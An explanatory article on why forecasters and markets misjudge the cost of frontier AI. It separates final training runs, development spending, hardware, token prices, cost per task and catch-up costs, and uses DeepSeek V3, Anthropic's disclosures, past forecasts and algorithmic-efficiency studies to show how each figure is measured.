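# Why forecasters and markets misjudge the cost of frontier AI capabilities

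## The different costs of an AI capability

The cost of training the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems is growing 3.5-fold a year, according to *Trends in AI* by the research group Epoch AI. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the price of an existing level of performance is falling about 13-fold a year. At least six separate quantities, including these two, are called "the cost of AI", so it is easy to hear about the falling price and wrongly conclude that building a leading model will soon be cheap.

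### Training, inference and the frontier

Most of the systems discussed here are language models, programs that read and write text. A model's behaviour depends on billions of stored numbers, called parameters. In training, the developer runs huge amounts of data through the model and gradually adjusts the parameters to improve its outputs. Inference is using the trained model to answer requests. A developer pays for training largely once per model, while each request adds to the cost of inference.

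Engineers measure computing work in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation. A model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, took between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers spread such work over thousands of specialised chips, mostly Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs).

Researchers usually define a capability as a score on a benchmark, which is convenient but a bit crude. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA Diamond, for example, is a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability available when it is released.

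### What it costs to make a model

The narrowest quantity is the cost of the **final training run**, the run that produces the released model. Developers seldom publish it, so outsiders work it out from training compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's peak FLOP per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

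The division gives the number of chip-hours, and the last term converts them to dollars. Denain and Wu assume a chip with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second that runs at 15 to 35% of that peak during the main phase of training and rents for $1.50 to $3 an hour. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP then costs about $22 million at 25% of peak and $2 an hour, and from $12 million to $56 million across the full ranges. The highest estimate is therefore four to five times the lowest, even when the FLOP count is exactly right.

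**Development cost** is everything the developer spends to produce the model, including experiments, failed runs, staff, data, hardware and the final run. It is much larger than the cost of the final run alone. Denain and Wu put OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing for research and development at about $5 billion, of which about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. The two costs can move in opposite directions. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in its final run than GPT-4.5 did, but probably more in its development as a whole. A forecast of rising costs for GPT-5 would therefore have been wrong about the final run and probably right about development.

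A company's total spending is larger still. Epoch AI estimates in *Our latest work* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That sum also covers inference and unreleased models, so it isn't the cost of any particular capability.

The third quantity, hardware cost, can be measured in two ways: as the cost of all the **hardware bought**, or as the cost of the **hardware use charged to one model**. The two differ because a company buys chips once and uses them for years. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the hardware behind OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, and that the final training run's share of that cost, plus electricity, was $40 million. The acquisition cost affects which companies can afford to compete, while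 the cost charged to one model affects whether that model is profitable.

The hardware cost of a training run also depends on the accounting method. Cottier and colleagues count the value the hardware loses during the run, which they put at roughly 32% a year, or 8% over 90 days. Epoch AI's older *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) spreads the purchase price evenly over two years of use, which assigns 12% of it to the same 90 days. Estimates based on rental prices include the cloud company's profit and are about twice as high, on average, as those from the first method. For a $1 billion cluster, a 90-day run therefore costs $80 million, $123 million or about $160 million, depending on the method.

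News reports confuse these figures. In 2025, The News International's *DeepSeek boasts 545% daily profitability potential* reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had spent under $6 million "on chips used to train the model". The sum was a rental charge for about 2.8 million chip-hours at roughly $2 each, and buying the chips would have cost far more.

### What it costs to use one

The fourth quantity is the **price per token**, the unit by which developers sell inference. A token is a word or a fragment of one, and BOND, an investment firm, cites OpenAI's rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 words. Developers charge less for input tokens than for output tokens. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 in 2023, and $1.75 and $14 for the far stronger GPT-5.2.

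A model's price per token is a poor guide to the total bill, partly because models split text into tokens differently. In *Switchcraft* (2026), a paper on choosing automatically between models, Qwen-3.5-9B needed about twice as many tokens as OpenAI's models for the same prompts. Reasoning models are a bigger problem because they generate long "thinking" text before they answer, and buyers pay for it at the output rate, usually without seeing it. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), this text accounted for 94.7% of the output cost of the median reasoning run.

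Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash the same lottery problem from a mathematics competition. Output tokens cost $14 per million for GPT-5.2 and $3 per million for Gemini. Both models answered correctly, but GPT-5.2 generated 1,023 tokens and Gemini 12,335, so the answer cost about 1.4 cents from GPT-5.2 and 3.7 cents from Gemini. Across eight models and nine sets of tasks, the model with the lower list price cost more to run in 21.8% of comparisons. In a revised version of their paper, *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, which uses twelve sets of tasks, the share is 32%.

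The fifth quantity is **cost per completed task**, which includes the money spent on failed attempts. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) defines the cost of one correct solution as the cost of an attempt divided by the probability that it succeeds. A model that charges 10 cents per attempt and succeeds one time in five costs 50 cents per solution, while one that charges 30 cents and succeeds nine times in ten costs about 33 cents. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and it leaves out the cost of finding out which attempt was right. A reader commenting under Roodman and Bye's article similarly objected that benchmark prices leave out the retries, checking and human sign-off that real work needs, and that their cost probably falls much more slowly. It's a good objection, and no data series with the same coverage as the benchmark data yet measures these costs.

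The price of a fixed capability is the price, on a given date, of the cheapest available model that reaches a set benchmark score. This is the price that falls 13-fold a year.

### What it costs to catch up

The sixth quantity is the **cost of matching a capability that someone else already has**. A second developer can skip many of the experiments the first had to run. Denain and Wu list several sources of help: publications and rumours, close study of the leading model's behaviour, distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and the knowledge that the capability is possible. A follower's spending is therefore a poor guide to what the leader paid for the same capability, and a worse guide to what the leader's next step will cost.

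How much followers save is less clear. If they could skip most experiments, final runs should take up a larger share of their research computing than of OpenAI's. Of the two Chinese companies that Denain and Wu examined, MiniMax fits that prediction and Z.ai doesn't. Epoch AI notes elsewhere that both still spend much more on experiments than on final runs.

### Price and cost

Price is what the buyer pays, and cost is what the seller spends to supply the capability. Forecasters often have data only on prices and draw conclusions about costs from them.

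Sellers can charge well above cost. OpenAI took in about $3.7 billion in 2024 and spent about $1.8 billion on inference. Epoch AI reads these figures as a plausible margin of about 50% on inference, though OpenAI lost money overall. DeepSeek put the daily cost of serving two of its models at $87,072 and the theoretical daily revenue at $562,027, but said actual revenue was substantially lower. Sellers can also charge below cost. According to Xu Chao (许超, 2026), in an article on token price wars for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, Microsoft reportedly lost more than $20 a month on the average subscriber to its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, before switching the service to per-token billing in June 2026.

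Prices can therefore change sharply when costs have barely moved. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, three weeks after putting it on sale, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk. The cost of running the model may have fallen somewhat in that time, but hardly by 80%. Phillips (2026) found in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices and the rent for the chips that produce them moved in opposite directions over the year.

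In another comment under Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr applies this point to the 13-fold figure: if investors are covering AI companies' losses, part of the fall in price is subsidy, and a curve that included the losses would be flatter. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial check by separately tracking open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Rival companies can host the same open-weight model, so competition should push its price down towards the cost of the computing. Any faster fall in the price of closed models then gives a measure of shrinking margins, though only a rough one. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of companies that host open-weight models, finds that many listed prices cluster near the official reference price, which suggests that hosts partly copy each other instead of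 pricing from their own costs.

### Both trends in one invented example

Suppose that a company called Alder leads the field and Birch follows. All the numbers are made up.

| | Start | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's final training run | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Alder's development cost | $500 million | $5 billion |
| Hardware that Alder bought for the run | $1.25 billion | $12.5 billion |
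| Benchmark score of Alder's newest model | 60% | 90% |
| Price per million tokens, Alder's newest model | $50 | $25 |
| Tokens per question, Alder's newest model | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Cost per question, Alder's newest model | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| Lowest price per question for a 60% score | $1.00 (Alder) | $0.01 (Birch) |
| Birch's final training run, for a 60% score | none yet | $5 million |

Alder's training bill has risen tenfold. The price of the older capability has fallen a hundredfold, because Birch's small model costs $1 per million tokens and uses only 10,000 tokens per question. Training costs have therefore risen about 3.2-fold a year and the price of the older capability has fallen about 10-fold a year, close to the measured rates. Alder's token price has halved, but a question to its best model costs twice as much as before.

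Better chips and methods let Birch reach a 60% score for $5 million. Alder has much the same chips and methods, but spends the savings, and much more money, on reaching 90%. An investor who sees Birch's $5 million and Alder's $1 billion and concludes that Alder wasted $995 million is comparing the cost of matching an old capability with the cost of creating a new one. Birch's $5 million also understates the cost of matching the old capability, because it leaves out Birch's own experiments, which cost, say, another $35 million.

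### Forecasters, and what counts as misjudging

Modellers, expert panels and investors all forecast these quantities. Modellers fit a curve to past data on computing, spending or prices and extend it, so anyone can check the assumptions. Expert panels pool the judgement of people who know the field, usually by asking each for a number, a date or a probability, and much of the reasoning stays private. Investors express a view by buying and selling. A share price combines beliefs about chip demand, profit margins, interest rates and other factors, so nobody can read a forecast of training cost directly from it.

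Showing that a forecaster or market misjudged a cost requires a forecast, stated beforehand, of one named quantity and a later measurement of that same quantity. Otherwise the same forecast could look accurate, slow or absurd depending on the measure used to check it. In 2024, Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. They counted the final training run's share of hardware costs, plus energy, starting from $40 million for GPT-4 in March 2023 and growing 2.4-fold a year. On that measure, the trend reaches $1 billion in late 2026. Cloud rental prices give a figure twice as high, which would reach $1 billion around the start of 2026. The cost of buying the hardware starts at $800 million and grows 2.5-fold a year, so it would reach $1 billion in mid-2023, before the forecast was published.

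Whether a forecast misjudged a cost also depends on its stated uncertainty. The 2023 study by Epoch AI gave $380 million as its best guess for the largest training run of 2025, with a 90% interval from $55 million to $1.5 billion. A measured cost of $1 billion would be far from the best guess but inside the interval, so the forecast would not be a misjudgement. However, an interval whose top is 27 times its bottom is a fairly weak prediction.

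It is hard to find a forecast by investors that can be checked. A drop in a chipmaker's shares after the release of a cheap model shows that some people changed their minds, but not about what. Judging whether a forecast was right requires something more specific, such as an analyst's dated estimate of chip sales or a company's published spending plan, which can be compared with later accounts.

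## What a training run costs and what developing a model costs

In December 2024 DeepSeek published the cost of a training run, about $5.6 million, though developers of leading models rarely disclose such figures. Many readers mistook it for the cost of developing a frontier model, and that mistake helped set off a fall in AI share prices in January 2025. DeepSeek also published its calculation, so anyone can check what the $5.6 million covers.

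### Pricing a run

Chip-hours times an hourly rent is one way to price a run. For a developer that owns its chips, Epoch AI's 2023 study of training costs gives two formulas:

hardware cost = (training time ÷ time until the chips are replaced) × number of chips × price per chip

electricity cost = training time × number of chips × power per chip × price per kilowatt-hour

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of the model's training run at $5.576 million, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. The run used a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 chip made for the Chinese market. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, took 2.664 million chip-hours. Teaching the model to handle longer documents took another 119,000, and post-training, which turns a text predictor into a usable assistant, took 5,000. The total was 2.788 million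 chip-hours, or a little under two months on the whole cluster.

The owner's formulas give a similar answer. If each chip costs $30,000 and lasts two years, or 17,520 hours, the run used up the equivalent of 159 chips, worth $4.8 million. Electricity adds about $200,000, at 0.7 kilowatts per chip and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The total of $5 million is a bit low because the formulas leave out servers, cooling and the network that connects the chips. Buying all 2,048 chips at that price would have cost $61 million.

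The number of chip-hours is plausible as well. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes six FLOP per parameter per token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them on any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To finish in the reported chip-hours, the chips would have needed to average about 35% of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which is the top of the range that Denain and Wu assume. That rate looks realistic because DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which the chips handle twice as fast.

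### From a $5.6 million run to a $5.6 million model

DeepSeek said in the same report that the figure covers only the official training of V3, not earlier research or ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. In an ablation experiment, engineers remove or change one part of a design at a time to see what it contributes. Because the figure is a chip-rental price, it also excludes salaries, bought data and the cost of serving users.

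The $5.6 million figure is a sound estimate of the rental value of the chips used in the final training run. At rents of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the same run costs between $4.2 million and $8.4 million. Many people took the figure as the cost of a frontier model, but it covers only the final run.

The inference also requires the final run to be most of the cost, and it isn't. The chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, in *DeepSeek Debates* (2025), estimated that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation and had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. That is nearly 300 times the headline figure, but it isn't the cost of V3, because the two companies share the servers, also use them for trading and serving users, and keep them when the project ends. At the 32% annual loss of value that Cottier and colleagues use, the servers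 would lose about $500 million in a year. That is a rough ceiling on the hardware cost of a year of research, because much of the fleet was doing other things. DeepSeek has not confirmed the estimate, and an outsider's count of chips could easily be off by a factor of two.

The model that drew the public's attention was R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3 and released in January 2025. DeepSeek first reported R1's cost in September 2025, in a paper in *Nature* that gave 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 an hour. Some headlines then gave $294,000 as the cost of a leading reasoning model, but that sum covers only the additional training that turned V3 into R1. The two runs together cost about $5.9 million. In the supplementary material, DeepSeek also acknowledged using older A100 chips for preparatory experiments on a smaller model, a kind of expense that the final-run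 figure omits.

The last step in the inference is that American developers were paying vastly more for the same thing. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disputed this in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), writing that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and that V3 came close to American models that were seven to ten months older. Willison (2025) reposted a note from a writer whom Anthropic had contacted to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also cost "a few tens of millions of dollars to train". Amodei is not a neutral source on a competitor, but he does compare one final training run with another. On that basis, DeepSeek's run was several times cheaper, not hundreds of times cheaper as in the popular version, which compared one run with a whole company's budget.

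### Past forecasts of training spending

People had been forecasting training costs for years before DeepSeek's figure appeared, and they made different mistakes. The standard of comparison here is Epoch AI's dashboard as of November 2026, which shows the training compute of frontier language models growing 5-fold a year since 2020 and training cost growing 3.5-fold a year.

*AI and Compute* (2018), an OpenAI post by Amodei and Danny Hernandez, reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. It suggested that the trend could continue for several more years, because the largest runs still used only a few million dollars' worth of hardware. Compute kept growing, but only about 5-fold a year. Over six years, 11.5-fold annual growth multiplies compute by about 2.3 million, and 5-fold growth multiplies it by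 about 16,000, so anyone who used the 2018 rate to plan six years ahead would have overestimated compute by a factor of roughly 150.

In a 2022 report, also called *AI and Compute*, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology calculated what training runs would cost if the 3.4-month doubling continued. Even if chips delivered twice as much computing per dollar every four years, the cost of a run would grow nearly tenfold a year. If a run cost $5 million in 2020, one in 2024 would cost about $44 billion, and by 2027 a single run would cost more than the United States produces in a year. Lohn and Musser correctly concluded that the trend in compute had a few years left at most and might already be slowing.

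Others also expected spending to slow sharply. Epoch AI's 2023 study projected that the cost of the most expensive run would grow only 1.6-fold a year from its $380 million guess for 2025, and cited the Georgetown work as pointing the same way. At that rate, a run would not cost $233 billion, about 1% of American output in 2021, until 2040. The study also included what it called a naive extrapolation, which continued the growth of 3.1-fold a year seen across all the systems in its dataset and reached $233 billion in 2032. The naive growth rate turned out much closer to today's 3.5-fold than the one adjusted by judgement, but the extrapolation started too low. It began from a Google model, Minerva, at $3.27 million, and by March 2023 it would have given about $8 million, a fifth of what Cottier and colleagues later estimated for GPT-4.

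The $380 million figure itself has held up well. Epoch AI later estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, cost about $490 million to train.

The 2.4-fold annual growth that Cottier and colleagues projected now looks slow. If cost has grown 3.5-fold a year from their starting point for GPT-4, it passed $1 billion around October 2025, a year earlier than projected. The Grok 4 estimate falls between the two growth paths, which give about $310 million and $740 million for the month of its release.

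In April 2024 Amodei, by then running Anthropic, told the *New York Times* journalist Ezra Klein that models then in training cost close to $1 billion and that runs in 2025 and 2026 would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. A few months later Amodei talked of $10 billion or even $100 billion by 2027. Extending Epoch AI's growth rate of 3.5-fold a year from GPT-4 gives about $2.5 billion for a run in mid-2026, or twice that at cloud rental prices. If Amodei's forecast for 2025 and 2026 was about final runs, it was high but not absurdly so. As a forecast of a developer's yearly computing bill, it was good. Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $6.8 billion on compute for training and inference. Epoch AI got the total by adding the $5.2 billion loss and $4.5 billion revenue that Anthropic expected,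 according to press reports of leaked projections.

| Forecast | What it implied | Epoch AI's latest figures imply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Compute grows 11.5-fold a year | 5-fold | Much too fast |
| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | Compute growth must soon slow | 5-fold, down from 11.5-fold | Right |
| Epoch AI, 2023, best guess | Cost grows 1.6-fold a year from $380 million in 2025 | 3.5-fold | Level good, growth too slow |
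| Cottier and colleagues, 2024 | $1 billion run by the start of 2027 | Late 2025 | About a year late |
| Amodei, 2024 | $5–10 billion runs in 2025–26 | About $2.5 billion in mid-2026 | Too high for one run |

These scores depend on outside estimates of training compute, which one developer said in December 2026 were too high. If the developer is right, actual growth has been slower, and Cottier and colleagues did better than the table suggests.

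### What Anthropic disclosed

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that public estimates were typically too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong thread, quotes a further sentence: "[i]n many cases they used considerably less." Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, repeated the claim on X the same day and, according to the thread, clarified that it includes post-training.

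At the rents and chip speeds in the previous section, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $225 million, with a range of $120 million to $560 million. Anthropic also uses Google's and Amazon's own chips, so its costs could differ, but most of the year's Claude models probably cost well under $500 million each to train.

The claim is narrower than some readers thought, because it covers only "most" of the models. The largest may be well above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the economics of training and replied in the thread, notes that the claim is consistent with Anthropic's top models, Mythos and Fable, having used more, and probably Opus 5.5 too. He guesses that Fable 5.0 used perhaps 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic has not said which models exceeded the threshold.

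The claim also covers only released models. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 noticed in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the strongest released Claude. The claim doesn't limit how much compute those three took, and it doesn't cover other developers. McCandlish said that Anthropic doesn't know its rivals' numbers but believes it trains more efficiently than they do, according to the Chinese outlet IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish added that a legal threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP could miss capable models.

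Outsiders guessed too high, and an estimate in *My picture of the present in AI*, a LessWrong discussion, shows their usual method. It starts with 300 megawatts of computing, enough to power about 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, which have a combined peak speed of 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Three months at 40% of that speed gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the final estimate for Mythos is about 10²⁷. The steps are reasonable, except perhaps the unstated assumption that a developer with 300 megawatts will spend three months of it on a single model. That may be true for Mythos, but it evidently wasn't for smaller models. Nesov had put the initial training of the Opus 4 series at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and, after the disclosure, roughly halved the amount of hardware in that estimate.

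### Why spending outgrew single runs

*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026) puts the company's spending at $433 million for all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending has grown threefold a year, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion. If a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs $225 million, Anthropic's third-quarter spending would have paid for more than 40 such runs.

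Anthropic's IPO filing lists $8.9 billion in compute costs for the first half of 2026. Less than a third of that went to serving Claude's customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Most of the remaining amount, about $6 billion, went to research and development.

Higher prices account for some of the rest. According to the amended filing, $5.0 billion of the third quarter's compute was under short-term commitments and cost "significantly more" than compute bought under multi-year deals (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), so the bill grew faster than the amount of compute. Anthropic is trying to avoid these prices by signing long contracts. Its commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure, came to about $895 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs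 jumped in the third quarter*).

Experiments probably explain most of the gap between the cost of a training run and the cost of developing a model. Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, notes that researchers and compute are only useful together, since ideas need testing and chips need something to test. In the model Tadepalli borrows, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If AI tools make researchers four times as productive, progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1, with the same chips, and by the full factor of four if the company also buys four times the research compute. A company whose staff get more done with AI therefore has a strong reason to buy more compute for experiments, even if no single run gets any bigger. The exponents are one forum writer's assumption, but the argument holds as long as labour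 and compute complement each other.

More of a model's improvement also now comes after pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's data, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, yet their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 133 to 140. The gain came from reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and the developer rewards good results. A developer can repeat this on one pretrained model and get several releases while paying for pretraining only once. That makes "the cost of training Claude 3.7" ambiguous, because an accountant could charge the shared pretraining to the first model, charge it to every model in full, or split it among them.

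The smaller runs were enough because algorithms had improved. Kaplan and McCandlish both credit better algorithms with much of the recent gain in capability. McCandlish still calls compute an important foundation of AI research. This is consistent with crediting algorithms, because much of that compute goes into finding better ones.

### The share that goes to final runs

Denain and Wu's figures for OpenAI in 2024 remain the best estimate of how a leading developer divides its compute. By their estimate, the final training runs of released models used about 10% of research compute, or about 7% of all compute once OpenAI's spending on inference is included. The figures cover one company in one year, and they count the training of any unreleased model as research.

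The range is much wider for Anthropic. Outside estimates imply that its largest 2026 model did most of its training in late 2025. If so, at the standard rent, Nesov's 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $675 million, about 10% of the $6.8 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in 2025. The higher guess of 10²⁷ FLOP would cost $2.25 billion, or a third. Anthropic has begun to publish some shares itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work used about 6% of its research compute in one week of July 2026, and research led by AI systems used about 12%. These figures don't separate final runs from experiments, and a single week would be a poor guide because a large run can occupy much of a cluster for months and then stop.

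If OpenAI's 10% applied to DeepSeek, V3's $5.6 million run would imply research compute of about $56 million, a small fraction of SemiAnalysis's estimate of what the servers cost. Some of the difference is hardware that DeepSeek used for other things, and some may arise because a company following others needs fewer experiments. The public figures don't show how much each factor contributes.

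## Algorithmic efficiency: the same result from less computation

Kaplan credits better algorithms with much of the recent growth in AI models' capabilities. Researchers put numbers on such claims by measuring algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computation a given result needs when the hardware stays the same. The gain between two dates is a ratio:

efficiency gain = FLOP needed then ÷ FLOP needed now, for the same score

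If a score took 10²⁴ FLOP in 2023 and 10²³ FLOP in 2025, the gain is tenfold over two years, or about 3.2-fold a year. Studies often report a halving time instead, meaning the number of months in which the compute needed for a fixed score falls by half. It converts to a yearly factor like this:

yearly factor = 2^(12 ÷ halving time in months)

A halving time of 16 months gives 2^0.75, or 1.68-fold a year. Eight months gives 2.8-fold, and two months gives 64-fold.

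Forecasters multiply the efficiency gain by the growth in training compute to get effective compute. If training runs get five times larger in a year and algorithms get three times more efficient, effective compute grows 15-fold. Published estimates of the efficiency gain, including their error bars, range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Over five years, with no extra chips, a threefold annual gain multiplies effective compute by 243 and a tenfold gain by 100,000.

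### Retraining to an old score

The most direct way to measure efficiency is to train newer models until they match an old one, and count the FLOP. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the boom in neural networks in 2012. They trained public versions of later designs from scratch on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, until the right label was among each model's top five guesses 79.1% of the time, which was AlexNet's score.

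EfficientNet-b0, a 2019 design, needed 22 times fewer passes through the photographs and half as many FLOP per pass, so it matched AlexNet with 44 times less computation. Over the seven years, the trend was for the required computation to halve every 16 months. Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same period.

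The measured gain depended on choices made in the experiment. The original AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also made the training adjustments shrink more smoothly over time, and this alone often raised the measured efficiency of the newer designs by a factor of two to four.

Ajeya Cotra drew on the study in a 2020 forecast of when AI would transform the economy, and Amodei cited its 1.68-fold annual rate in 2025 while guessing that the current rate was about fourfold. But the 1.68-fold rate described only image recognition. For machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold gain in three years, which means the computation needed halved about every six months.

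Retraining also misses progress that makes something possible for the first time. Hernandez and Brown thought that scaling up a 2013 game-playing system to match AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, could easily have taken at least 1,000 times as much compute. Nobody ran that experiment, so the data don't include the saving, and they thought 44-fold might be a serious underestimate for that reason. They estimated that effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018, by multiplying a 25-fold efficiency gain by the 300,000-fold growth in compute reported in OpenAI's 2018 post.

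### Fitting scaling laws

No one will spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a 2018 design to measure its performance, so researchers estimate it from scaling laws, the regular curves along which a model's errors fall as its training compute rises. They fit one equation, with terms for compute and release date, to many published models. The release-date term captures the improvement that growth in compute doesn't explain, and the researchers interpret it as the effect of better algorithms.

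Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (2022) applied this approach to about a hundred image-recognition models and estimated that the compute needed for a given result halved every nine months, a 2.5-fold efficiency gain per year. Hernandez and Brown had found a yearly gain of 1.68-fold on the same benchmark. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the 95% interval for Epoch's halving time as 4 to 25 months, which corresponds to a yearly gain of between 1.4-fold and 8-fold.

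The usual figure of "about threefold a year" comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covered 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold reduction each year (interval 1.8 to 6.4). That compounds to about 22,000-fold over the period. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the field for governments, still cites the study for its estimate of two- to sixfold a year.

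The study's lead author, Anson Ho, has since described a serious weakness in it. The equation assumes that every developer has equally good software at any given date. If the developers with the best methods also run the largest models, the equation can't separate the effect of better methods from the effect of size. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower, which Ho calls "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The study's estimate also covers only pretraining and ends in 2023, so it is a poor guide to models that gain much of their ability in later stages of training.

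### The Rosetta Stone study

Models since 2023 have improved so fast that any single benchmark becomes too easy within a year or two, which leaves little time to measure a trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They fitted this equation to 1,324 scores:

score = σ(slope × (model's capability − benchmark's difficulty))

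Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. Two models that never took the same benchmark still get comparable capability estimates, as long as other models link their benchmarks. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best models gained about 0.55 units a year.

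They then related capability to compute:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

The number k is how much capability a developer gains from more compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb ÷ k). Ho and colleagues estimated k from models that share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. They had enough data for three families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, and the average k was 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose 0.297 a year, which implies that the training compute needed for the same capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

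The weakest part of the estimate is k, which comes from only 12 models by one company. Because k appears in an exponent, small changes in it change the result a lot. Llama 2's k of 0.20 gives a fourfold rate, Llama 3.1's 0.12 gives twentyfold, and the full range is from onefold (no progress) to 50-fold. Sixfold is a reasonable central guess, but it is too uncertain to use in a forecast as if it were a measurement.

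By the same equation, if compute grows fivefold a year, it adds 0.168 × ln 5, or about 0.27 units of capability. That is roughly half of the frontier's yearly gain, and software provides the rest.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) gives compute a much larger share of the credit. In its data on 809 models, compute accounts for 80 to 90% of frontier performance on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. But the training compute of the best models in the data grows nearly 5,000-fold between late 2022 and early 2025, while fivefold annual growth would give about 50-fold. The best early model in the data is a 70-billion-parameter Llama, so GPT-4 is evidently missing, probably because OpenAI never published its training compute. The low starting point makes the growth in compute, and therefore its share of the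 credit, look larger.

### Progress at the frontier and catching up

To predict how good the best models will be next year, forecasters need to estimate how much a leading developer will gain from better algorithms, which is progress at the frontier. Predicting how soon a smaller company could match today's best model requires a different measure, catch-up efficiency, which is the yearly fall in the compute required for an existing capability.

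Catch-up is easier to measure than progress at the frontier, because researchers can list the models that reached a given score and compare how much compute each one took. To measure progress at the frontier, they have to compare the newest model with an extrapolation of how an old design would have performed with far more compute than anyone ever gave it.

Catch-up is likely to be faster because a follower has the kinds of help that Denain and Wu list, including distillation, and can tune a small design many times, which is too expensive with the largest runs.

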